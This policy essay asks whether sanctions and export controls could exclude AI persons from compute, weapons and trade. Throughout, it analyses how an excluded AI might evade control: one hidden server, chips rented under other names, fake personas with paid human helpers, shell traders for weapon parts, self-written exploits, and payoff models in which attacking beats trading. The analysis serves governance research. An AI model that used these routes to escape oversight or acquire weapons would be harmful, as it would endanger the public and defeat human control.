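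Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reports that this loophole appeared after the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Biden's worldwide licensing system. A year later, BIS announced that sales to these subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023. The requirement covered chips that Chinese companies owned abroad, but still not chips they rented.

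BIS's powers concern the movement of goods, so it was unclear whether it could regulate cloud contracts. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to close the rental gap. The bill was still not law in early December. BIS's new rule, in force since 19 November, avoids the problem by regulating the chips inside the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

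Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. It applies to the combined total of data centres that are linked to work as one. The rule also applies when the owner of chips already abroad starts using them for a large Chinese customer, even if that owner had no part in the original sale.

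Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future chips. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of smuggling too high. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes exemptions for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and for American companies operating in the five countries if they file monthly reports.

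The rule is only a few weeks old, and its effect on Chinese labs is mostly a forecast, but it has already affected their suppliers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, and reports an expectation that Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them abroad. According to Nanos and colleagues, the rule still allows Chinese companies to build data centres inside the United States and use them from China.

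The Treasury, which runs most US sanctions, wrote this rule on rented computing with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury could adapt the rule to AI persons by replacing "headquartered in China" with "on the list". The duty on whoever holds the chips would be especially useful, since it covers data centres that never dealt with an American seller. But an AI could run at a foreign data centre on eight H100s, which come to about 1% of the limit, and a limit low enough to apply to that AI would also cover thousands of small businesses.

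### Where is the chip, and who is using it?

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 kilometres:

distance ≤ (reply time × 200 km per millisecond) ÷ 2

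A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a chip in Shenzhen couldn't pass for one in Virginia, though it might pass for one in Hong Kong. This location check also depends on the chip's key staying secret and on someone querying the chip regularly.

By December 2025 Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for exported chips. The main requirements BIS announced in November 2026 concentrate on checking customers and do not include location checks.

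Location checks would have helped with Megaspeed's missing chips and would make dummy servers useless, because a dummy can't produce a real chip's signature. They would do much less against an excluded AI, because they show that a chip is still in the data centre in Johor where it should be, but an AI could be renting it there under someone else's name.

Cloud companies are responsible for finding out who is using their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The duties BIS has imposed since then are narrower. Exporters who want to sell H200s to China must meet conditions on customer checks and remote access, and under the November rule data centres must check for direct or indirect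 Chinese ownership or control. This check goes further than the suspended affiliates rule, which counts only ownership.

These checks would have to change for AI persons. A cloud company can look up where a customer has its headquarters, but not whether the customer's director takes orders from an AI. It might learn more by monitoring how its chips are used, since training a large model occupies thousands of them for weeks in a recognisable pattern. But a single excluded AI answering emails and writing code would look much like any other customer's AI agent, and cloud companies generally promise not to inspect what their customers run.

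### Slowing a country and excluding one AI

Export controls on chips to China can work even if some chips get through. A Chinese lab that wants 100,000 chips and gets 30,000 trains a smaller model or trains it later, so every chip that inspectors stop helps. But an attempt to keep one AI off computers altogether fails as soon as one copy is running where nobody can reach it.

How few chips that takes depends mainly on memory. A model's weights have to fit on the chips that run it, so the minimum number of chips is

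chips = (number of weights × bytes per weight) ÷ memory per chip

plus some room for the work in progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, has about a trillion weights, most of them stored in half a byte each, and takes up about 600 gigabytes. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, which is just enough, and eight H200s hold 1,128. A single server can therefore run a model of this size. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of theirs, and some current models are probably larger. One three times as big would need about 24 H100s.

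CNAS estimates that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, enough to run 17,500 copies of such a model at eight chips per copy, or about 5,800 at 24. These figures understate the problem, because one copy on one server can handle dozens of tasks at once. At eight chips per copy, an excluded AI that wanted a single copy would need $480,000 to buy the chips at $60,000 each, double the normal price.

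A high rate of interception doesn't help much either. Suppose the authorities stop 90% of attempts to buy or rent a server. A lab that depends on thousands of servers would lose nine tenths of them, but an AI that needs only one would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting it in ten independent attempts, and a 96% chance in thirty. A failed attempt might expose the AI's accounts and helpers and so spoil later ones, but the authorities would still have to stop every attempt.

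An AI would find it harder to hide a large cluster from the authorities than a single server. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 140 megawatts with its cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes. It also needs a grid connection, a large building that satellites can photograph, and a supplier that will notice if the building is empty. One server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car uses.

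Whether a few hidden copies of an AI are acceptable depends on the exclusion's purpose. They may be if people mainly want to stop a tolerable AI from becoming much more powerful, as Salib and Goldstein do. If the AI is already trying to do serious harm, a few copies could be enough for it to continue. Blocking would also make things worse in one respect. It forbids US companies to host the AI, so even an AI that only wanted to keep running would have to look for a hidden server.

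### Chips outside American reach

Sanctions can reach TSMC and the big cloud companies, but many chips are already out of reach. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. The owners of these chips include universities, start-ups and small data centres in dozens of countries. Some will sell their chips when newer ones arrive, and a chip too old to train a leading model can still run one. The US can't recall these chips or add location checks to their hardware.

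China also makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. Huawei has probably increased its output since. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was weaker than Nvidia's best but had 128 gigabytes of memory, more than Nvidia's H100. Eight of them could hold a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, so 200,000 could run 25,000 copies.

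That output is small compared with China's own demand, which is why Chinese companies have gone to such trouble to get Nvidia chips. An excluded AI would have to outbid them. Buying a large cluster this way would be expensive and would probably need the Chinese government's consent. The extra cost of one server would hardly matter, though, and Huawei is already under such heavy US restrictions that the threat of more would do little to deter it from selling.

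A Chinese seller might refuse for other reasons. The Chinese government has its own interest in controlling AI, and Chinese law applies to servers in Chinese data centres. But that would be China's decision, and US sanctions could influence it only slightly.

### Enough to run and enough to train

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that an AI wanted to train a successor from scratch, and that this took 10²⁶ operations. An H100 in a well-run cluster manages about 400 trillion useful operations per second, which gives these times:

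| Chips the AI controls | Copies it could run, at eight chips each | Time to train the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 1 | 1,000 years |
| 760 H100s, about the limit in the November rule | 95 | 10½ years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,250 | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 12,500 | 1 month |

The limit in the November rule suits its purpose, because a Chinese lab that stayed under it would take a decade to train this model. A similar limit would slow an AI person's attempt to replace itself just as much, but the AI person could still run and trade, as Salib and Goldstein intend.

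Scattered chips are also less suited to training AI models than to running them. Chips exchange results constantly during training, so most large runs use thousands of chips housed together and linked by very fast connections. Researchers have trained models across distant sites, but slow links make this harder as the models grow. An AI with 1,250 hidden servers in 1,250 places could run a copy of itself on each, but it would struggle to use them as a single cluster.

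But the AI could improve with less computing. It could do a little more training on its own weights, if it had them, or on a model that anyone can download. If that took 1% as much computing, 760 H100s could do it in about 38 days. Without any training, it could also write better tools for itself or have many copies work on a problem together.

Training methods are also improving. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, 760 H100s could train the successor in about 14 months by 2028, instead of 10½ years. A limit on compute for AI persons would have to fall at a similar rate to have the same effect. But the AI would still need its eight chips to run, so each cut would bring the limit closer to what an obedient AI needs for ordinary work.

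## Would exclusion from weapons hold?

An exclusion would probably keep an AI person from buying missiles or tanks, because governments already decide who may have them. It would be much weaker against ordinary parts that can go into a weapon, and it would do very little about weapons that consist only of code or knowledge.

### Finished arms need a government's permission

A chip maker may sell to anyone unless a rule forbids it, but an arms maker usually needs a licence from its government for each export. In the United States, the State Department grants these licences. The application names the final user, and for many weapons the buyer's government must promise not to pass them on. Other large exporters have similar systems. An AI person would therefore be refused by default, as it would under the registry in *Law at the Speed of AI*. A new copy of it would be refused too, even if no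 sanctions list named it, because no seller would have a licence to supply it.

A sanctions listing would add a second barrier. If a middleman got a licence by lying about the final user, the bank, the shipping company and the insurer would still have to refuse the deal, and one of them might notice the lie that the licensing officer had missed. But all these checks depend on knowing who the real buyer is, so a middleman who hid the buyer well enough could get past all of them.

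Export licences also don't cover domestic sales, such as an AI person in Texas buying rifles from a local shop. American gun dealers must run a background check on the buyer, and when a company buys a gun, one of its officers fills in the purchase form. Nobody wrote those rules with AI persons in mind, so Congress would have to decide whether an AI may own a gun. But a few rifles would be little use to an AI without people or robots to carry them, and gun shops don't sell the weapons that could threaten a country.

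### North Korea's best customer

The UN Security Council first restricted the arms trade with North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and the ban now covers all arms imports and exports. Russia voted for the ban but later became the largest buyer of North Korean arms.

Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN expert panel that had begun to investigate Russia's purchases. In October 2024, six months after the panel's mandate ran out, eleven countries, including the US, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue its work, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

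Nobody may legally buy arms from North Korea, but Russian ships carried as many as 9 million shells and rockets out of the country in 2024, in 49 shipments, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles that year. In return, Russia sent at least one air defence vehicle and more refined oil than the UN allows. The figure of 9 million comes from one unnamed government. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million for the longer period from August 2023 to March 2025. The trade was huge by either estimate, and the Centre counted fewer kinds of ammunition.

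The embargo didn't even cause much delay. In August 2024 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and found a part whose markings suggest that North Korea made it that year. North Korea and Russia share a border, and Russia used its own ships and trains, so the trade needed few outsiders whom the US could threaten.

To get weapons, an excluded AI would need a government that wanted its help as badly as Russia wanted North Korea's shells. It might find one, for instance by offering to design weapons. But the shells went to Russia's own army, whereas a government that armed an AI would risk the AI later using the weapons against it, so most governments would rather hire the AI and keep the weapons.

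North Korean labourers build military drones in factories at Alabuga in Russia, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). An excluded AI could likewise work for an arms maker without owning any weapons. A ban on buying weapons would not prevent this, so the rule would also have to limit what AIs may do for arms makers.

### Sellers with nothing to lose

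North Korea also looks for smaller customers. In late 2024, officials of its main arms-dealing agency had a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in Tether's stablecoin, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). In January 2025, another official sold military radios and ground radar to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in the same stablecoin.

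These sellers are the most likely source of finished arms for an excluded AI because they have no licence or reputation to lose. The AI would still need someone to collect the weapons. Tether can also freeze its tokens, but it first has to learn which wallets are involved in the deal.

Finished arms are nevertheless hard to find, even for a government. In August 2024 OFAC sanctioned an Italian, Giulio Sfoglietti, and a Turkish arms company over an effort to buy more than $150 million of ammunition and equipment for the Russian military. The U.S. Treasury's *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* describes approaches to possible suppliers in Africa, Asia, the Caucasus and Iran, but doesn't give the amount they delivered. A buyer as well connected as Russia wouldn't have to search so widely if arms were easy to get.

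### Earning money under other people's names

An AI under full blocking would also have to earn money without revealing who it was. The nearest precedent is North Korea's remote workers, who do programming jobs for foreign companies under false names.

In 2017 the UN Security Council gave all countries until the end of 2019 to send home any North Koreans earning money there. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Korean labourers still work in at least 17 countries, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Most do ordinary jobs in China and Russia. Even governments with intelligence services can only estimate their number to within a factor of three.

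The programmers earn the most per head. MSMT puts their total income for 2024 at $350 million to $800 million, slightly less than the year before. It counts 1,000 to 2,000 of them abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, with average earnings of about $10,000 a month. Even the maximum of 3,200 workers would earn only $384 million a year at that rate, so either there are more workers than MSMT can confirm or the $800 million figure is too high.

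A worker takes on a false identity, applies for remote jobs and then has to get the pay to North Korea. In late 2024 one worker operated at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States, and used some of them as references for others. Files that the workers accidentally exposed online included CVs for invented people and model answers to interview questions. The workers create these identities with AI, as Arnold also found, and their tools include ChatGPT.

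The workers still need human helpers, because an employer may want to see identity documents, send a laptop to a home address and pay into a bank account. MSMT found that helpers got workers through identity checks, set up their remote access and moved their money. It considers workers inside North Korea easier to disrupt than those abroad because the workers inside depend more on helpers.

OFAC and prosecutors have therefore concentrated on the helpers. In March 2026 OFAC listed six people and two entities in a network across North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain, according to *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026). In April the Justice Department announced the sentencing of two Americans who had helped a scheme earn North Korea more than $5 million.

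On 28 October OFAC listed ten more people and one organisation. It said the networks had used AI tools along with cryptocurrency and money laundering (Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity*, 2026). OFAC accuses two of the ten, both Russians, of converting more than $3 million each for North Korea (Greig, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, 2026). Australia and the European Union also imposed sanctions related to North Korea that month (The Korea Times, *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*, 2026).

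Two thefts described by MSMT show how much the helpers matter. In March 2024, programmers who were probably North Korean stole about $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from an online game called Munchables, where one of them worked as a developer. The services they tried to use allowed only small transfers. They cashed out $6,220 and returned the stolen funds. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had brokers in Hong Kong, Russia and elsewhere, and had probably turned all of it into ordinary money by September.

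Unlike these programmers, an excluded AI wouldn't need sleep or a salary, and it could run thousands of personas at once. Since companies hire AI agents openly, it could also pose as somebody else's agent without pretending to be human. But it has no passport, home address or relatives abroad, so it would depend at least as much as North Korea does on paid strangers, any of whom could be arrested or keep the money. If it ran more personas, it would need more helpers, or the same few would have to handle suspiciously large sums.

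If North Korea's experience is a guide, sanctions would not stop such an AI from earning, and several hundred million dollars a year would buy a lot of weapons. A narrower exclusion would avoid part of the problem, because an AI barred only from weapons and large amounts of compute can earn its living openly, which lets its bank see what it buys.

### Western parts in Russian and Iranian weapons

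Weapons also contain many ordinary parts. A missile needs some of the same cheap electronics as a washing machine, and no government licenses every sale of those.

Investigators have taken apart many captured and crashed weapons to see who made the parts. In January 2024, the KSE Institute and a group of sanctions experts published an analysis of 2,797 foreign components found in Russian military equipment. About 95% carried the brands of companies from countries that had sanctioned Russia, and 72% carried American brands. Conflict Armament Research examined Iranian-designed drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and reported in November 2022 that 82% of the parts came from US-based companies.

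The same group found 290 foreign electronic components in one North Korean missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024. About three quarters were American brands, and most of those with a readable date were made between 2021 and 2023. This is the most discouraging of the three results for anyone designing an exclusion, because North Korea had been under an arms embargo since 2006, whereas Russia might have been using up old stocks.

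A brand identifies the company that designed a part, but doesn't show that the company sold it to Russia or knew where it went. The samples also include only recovered weapons, and parts with clear markings are easier to identify. So the percentages are good evidence that Western parts get through, but they don't reliably measure how many.

### How the parts travel

The parts usually reach Russia through trading companies in countries that haven't joined the sanctions. The U.S. Treasury describes the suppliers of Promtekh, a Russian company that was already on the SDN List. A company in France related to Promtekh set up a Turkish firm, Enutek, in December 2022, ten months after the invasion of Ukraine. Enutek made hundreds of shipments to Promtekh's subsidiaries, including electronics that the US and its allies consider most useful to Russia's weapons makers. Another Turkish supplier, a food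 marketing company by name, sent more than 200 shipments. Five more suppliers were in Hong Kong.

Sanctioning Promtekh had not stopped its supplies, so OFAC sanctioned its suppliers too. Sanctions on suppliers work only until someone registers a new trading company. An excluded AI could use the same kind of company, and as with any nominee, the company's owners and papers would be hard to check.

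Some manufacturers allegedly helped evade sanctions. The Treasury says Fagima, an Italian maker of machine tools, worked with a Russian buying agent to send its machines through other countries and kept helping his network after OFAC listed him in June 2024. OFAC listed Fagima and two of its managers that August. Machine tools are easier to control than cheap chips because they are large and expensive, few companies make them, and the makers often have to service them.

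### What the controls changed

Export controls have reduced Russia's supply of parts and raised their price. The KSE Institute found that Russia's imports of goods used on the battlefield were worth about 10% less from January to October 2023 than in a similar period before the full-scale invasion. Imports of a broader group of critical components were worth nearly 30% less.

These figures measure spending, and Russia was paying more for each item. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that from 2021 to 2024 Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for buyers elsewhere. The quantity Russia received must therefore have fallen by more than its spending. If prices had risen by 40% on average, for example, spending 10% less would buy 36% fewer goods.

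A shortage of that size matters to an army that uses up thousands of missiles and drones, but it would matter much less to an AI that wanted parts for fifty drones, because the AI could easily afford to pay double for a few hundred chips.

Russia, however, already had arms factories, engineers and test ranges, and needed only the missing parts. An AI would also have to find people or robots to assemble the weapons and somewhere to test them, and neighbours or employees might notice. The parts are the easiest ingredient to get, so it would make more sense to control explosives and specialised machines. A seller can reasonably ask why a software business wants explosives, but can't question everyone who buys a small electric motor. The same problem is worse with laboratory supplies, because a tiny amount of a dangerous organism could do enormous harm.

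### The exploit broker

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software, for instance to break into a phone. Governments and criminals buy exploits from brokers.

On 24 February 2026, OFAC sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and several associates. OFAC relied on an executive order about cyberattacks, and the State Department also sanctioned the broker under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which had never been used before (Baker McKenzie). OFAC said Operation Zero had acquired at least eight tools that an American company had made only for the US government and certain allies, and had sold them to at least one unauthorised user (MeriTalk).

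Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero* reports that Peter Williams, an Australian employee of the American company, stole the tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency. That is roughly $160,000 per tool. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a court sentenced him to more than seven years in prison in the week of the sanctions.

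Blocking makes the broker's next deal harder, but it can't undo the earlier ones. A missile can go to only one buyer, whereas Operation Zero could sell a tool and keep a copy, and so could its customer. The listing came as much as four years after the thefts began.

A listing also does little to break up a business that needs only skilled people and computers. In June 2018 the Treasury sanctioned a group of firms that had helped Russian intelligence with hacking. People connected with those firms later set up a network of new technology companies, some registered in the names of relatives. The Treasury listed several of these companies in August 2024.

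Sanctioned buyers can find sellers too. Since at least February 2025, a North Korean hacking group has rented ransomware from Qilin, a Russia-based criminal gang. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to MSMT, one victim was an American healthcare provider. Qilin rents its software to criminals as a business, so it would have no obvious reason to refuse an AI that paid.

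### What blocking can do about a copy

Each missile the authorities intercept leaves the buyer with one fewer, but a buyer who gets a single copy of code can make the rest. The authorities would therefore have to stop every attempt, as with a single hidden server. The price and the quantity hardly matter, and at best an exclusion could cause delay.

Delaying a sale helps more here than in the other markets because exploits go out of date. Once a software maker learns of the flaw and fixes it, the exploit stops working on updated machines. If sanctions held up a sale for six months and the maker fixed the flaw in five, the buyer would get something nearly useless. But most of the protection would come from the fix, which also protects people from buyers who aren't on any sanctions list.

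Punishing insiders like Williams also makes sense, because a copy is best stopped before it leaves the building. Such punishment falls under ordinary criminal law, which would apply whether the customer was an AI or a human.

None of this stops an AI from writing its own exploits. Such an AI wouldn't need a broker, and would be more likely to compete with one. Blocking might then make it harder for the AI to collect payment for what it sells. Knowledge is even harder to keep from an AI, which may already have learned a dangerous method in training or be able to work it out from published research. Neither involves a bank or shipping company, so OFAC has nobody to threaten.

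### Ranking the three markets

Exclusion would hold best for finished arms, less well for parts and worst for code.

| Market | Who could stop the AI | How much it would need | Could it do without a seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished arms | Licensing officials, then banks and shippers | Often many, but one could be enough for the worst weapons | Only with a factory |
| Ordinary parts | Mostly small trading companies | A few hundred could be enough for a small attack | No, but there are thousands of sellers |
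| Code and knowledge | The person who has the secret, or the maker who fixes the flaw | One copy | Yes, if it is capable enough |

Exclusion would hold best for finished arms because a government must approve any lawful sale, and few governments would want to arm an AI they couldn't control. North Korea is the main evidence against this ranking, but its arms trade depended on a powerful neighbour that was at war and short of ammunition. An AI that found a similar patron would escape exclusion in all three markets.

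Exclusion would work much less well for weapons parts. Sanctions on Russia have raised the prices of parts and reduced the quantities it can get. Similar effects would hurt an AI trying to equip an army but barely affect one planning a single attack. The exclusion would be stronger if it concentrated on the few items, such as explosives and advanced machine tools, that have little to do with an AI's ordinary business.

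Code comes last because a capable AI can make it and anyone can copy it. It is also the weapon an AI could use most easily, without hiring anyone to carry it. Money spent on fixing software would probably protect people better than a list of AIs barred from buying exploits.

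## Would exclusion give AIs a reason to obey or a reason to hide?

Exclusion gives an AI person a reason to obey if the AI can avoid exclusion by behaving well. If the law shuts an AI out whatever it does, the AI loses little by hiding and might even gain by fighting. This risk is small for a ban on weapons, because such a ban leaves most of an AI's lawful trade alone, and much larger for a ban on computing power.

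### What trade and war are worth

Salib and Goldstein put numbers on the choice between war and trade. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. A side that attacks while the other does nothing gets 5,000 and leaves its victim with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. One round of honest trade brings each side only 3 points, but they can trade again the next day. Trade becomes worth more than an attack after

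rounds = value of a successful attack ÷ value of one round of trade

which is 5,000 ÷ 3, or 1,667 rounds.

In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein assign arbitrary values of 10 points to an attack and 4 to a round of trade, so three rounds of trade are worth more than an attack. The result also requires that neither side knows when trading will stop. If both knew the last day, each would plan to attack just before it, then a day earlier to strike first, and so on, until both chose to attack immediately.

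Salib and Goldstein don't apply their model to sanctions. The table below extends it, using invented figures for the effects of different bans.

| What the law lets the AI buy | One round of trade | A successful attack | Rounds before trade is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| Everything except compute | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| Nothing | 0 | 5,000 | Never |
| Everything except weapons | 3 | 2,500 | 834 |
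| Everything except compute, if this also makes the AI weaker | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

Compute is the main thing the AIs in the model want from people. If they can't buy it, the rest of their trade might be worth only 1 point a round, and peace would take three times as long to become worth more than an attack. An attack would still be worth 5,000 points, because the winner could take the computers.

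The last two rows are more encouraging. A ban makes peace more attractive if it reduces the value of an attack by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of trade. A weapons ban probably does, since the AI can still sell vaccines and buy chips. A compute ban could make peace more or less attractive, because the chips an AI uses for harmless projects also make it more dangerous.

A cap on compute would damage trade less than a complete ban. By comparative advantage, an AI short of chips would also have more reason to pay people for work that would otherwise use its chips.

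### An impatient AI

The model also treats a gain in ten years as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more rounds before trade wins. That is too optimistic. If each round is worth slightly less to the AI than the one before, the total value of trade has a ceiling, however long it continues:

total value of trade = value of one round ÷ share of value lost per round

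With 3 points a round, the total exceeds 5,000 only if the AI discounts each round by less than 0.06%. If a round lasts a day, that is about 20% a year. With 1 point a round, the limit is 0.02% a day, or about 7% a year. An AI that discounted the future by 10% a year would therefore keep the peace if it could buy compute and attack if it couldn't.

The same arithmetic applies to a perfectly patient AI that fears officials will cut it off. At 3 points a round, a 20% yearly chance of losing all its trade would be enough to make an early attack more attractive. Unpredictable listings could therefore undermine peace even with AIs that are never listed. The percentages depend on the invented length of a round, but a higher risk of being cut off favors attack whatever the length.

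People also earn 3 points a round from trade, so they too would have less reason to keep the peace if a ban reduced that. Salib told Filan that even a tax on AIs' transactions would slightly weaken the incentive to cooperate, and could make war the better choice if the payoffs from peace and war were already close.

### Something to lose

The best argument for exclusion as a punishment is that trade gives an AI something to lose. Salib asked why Jeff Bezos doesn't take all of Amazon's money, convert it to bitcoin and move to Russia. He answered that access to Amazon's markets is worth far more in the long run. An AI with customers and savings would be in a similar position, unlike one that owns nothing and already expects to be switched off.

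A threat of exclusion deters an AI only to the extent that getting caught would leave it worse off than obeying. Suppose an AI earns $10 million a year lawfully and could still earn $1 million a year in hiding if excluded. If officials exclude AIs only for breaking the rules, a violation puts $9 million a year at risk. If officials have already excluded every AI from all trade, this one earns $1 million a year whether or not it breaks other rules, so the threat of exclusion doesn't deter it.

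A class ban that covers only weapons avoids this problem. The AI still has nearly all of its $10 million to lose, so officials can threaten to cut off the rest of its trade if it tries to buy a missile. Punishment alone would be riskier, because officials could act only after an AI's first violation, which could be catastrophic with some weapons.

When an AI has copies, it is harder to tell whether exclusion punishes conduct or bans a class. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. If so, excluding a thousand copies for what one of them did would still punish conduct. But if the copies had developed different goals, most of them would be excluded for something they neither did nor wanted.

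### A way back

Sanctions meant to change behaviour offer relief in return for compliance, so the target has to know what would earn that relief. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, advise governments to choose a limited goal, state it publicly from the start and communicate it to the target. A demand that an AI stop buying laboratory equipment meets that standard, but a demand that it stop being an AI doesn't, because no AI can comply.

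A class ban could include a way out, such as a safety test or several years of clean records, but AIs that qualified would have to regain access in practice. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, review evidence that the damage to trade and investment often continues after governments lift sanctions. If banks still refused an AI's business after OFAC had removed it from the list, other AIs would notice that obeying hadn't helped it.

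AIs might also read a broad ban as a sign of hostility. In Salib and Goldstein's model with trade, lasting peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes, and each side prefers peace only if it expects the other to choose it too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. Blocking every AI person from its first day would suggest the opposite. A ban on buying missiles need not suggest hostility, because most people can't buy them either.

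### How often sanctions change behaviour

Sanctions on countries have a mixed record. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and found that sanctions succeeded in about a third. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, extends the record to 2014 and finds the same rate in 224 episodes. He counts an episode as a success if the government that imposed the sanctions got at least part of what it wanted and the sanctions contributed substantially. Adding his two periods together gives these results:

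| Goal | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 23 | 46 | 50% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 29 | 90 | 32% |
| Weakening a country's military | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 36 | 28% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Asking an AI to keep better records would be a modest demand, but asking it to give up the means of becoming more powerful is closer to trying to weaken a country's military, a goal that sanctions achieved less often. Hufbauer also found that sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes when the two governments had been on cordial terms and in 18% when they had been hostile. If that pattern holds for AIs, sanctions would work best on AIs that already trade peacefully and worst on the ones people fear most.

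The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, and gives higher success rates. Using an earlier version, The New York Times (2022) reported that governments had at least partly achieved about half of their stated goals and completely achieved about 35%. However, the database relies on official statements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, and they have an obvious reason to overstate their success. The success rate also depends on whether sanctions still in force are counted. Felbermayr and colleagues report that of 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40% were still in place, 40% had ended in full or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure. The success rate is therefore about 40% if ongoing cases are included and about two thirds if they are not.

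Critics think even a one-third success rate is too high. An earlier edition of Hufbauer's study counted 40 successes in 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 and accepted only five as successes, partly because military force had settled many of the others.

Sanctions also look weaker than they are because of a selection effect. Governments usually threaten sanctions before imposing them. A target that would give in under sanctions has good reason to give in to the threat, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on stubborn targets. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research that counted threats as well, in which targets changed their policies in more than half the cases. Threats worked better when the demands were precise and the likely costs were high.

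This favours excluding AI persons for their conduct. A credible threat of exclusion could prevent violations without OFAC listing anybody, but it can't deter AIs if every AI is already banned from its first day.

All these figures come from disputes between governments, and an AI has no voters or generals to press it to give in. We can also learn little from them about denying access, since a weapons ban could keep weapons from an AI that never changed its mind.

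### Lawful customers

Banks often refuse more business than the law requires, which is called over-compliance. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for illegally handling payments for countries under US sanctions. Other banks learned from this that a risky customer can cost far more than it brings in.

Suppose a bank earns $300 a year from an AI person's account and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI is secretly an excluded one. If the bank assumes a single violation would bring the maximum penalty of $377,700, its expected loss is about $378 a year. That is more than it earns from the account, so the bank should close the account even though the customer is almost certainly innocent.

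Cautious banks can push lawful customers, such as charities, towards payments that are harder to trace. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers, and 42% had at some point carried cash instead. The banks were worried about money laundering and terrorism as well as sanctions, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions.

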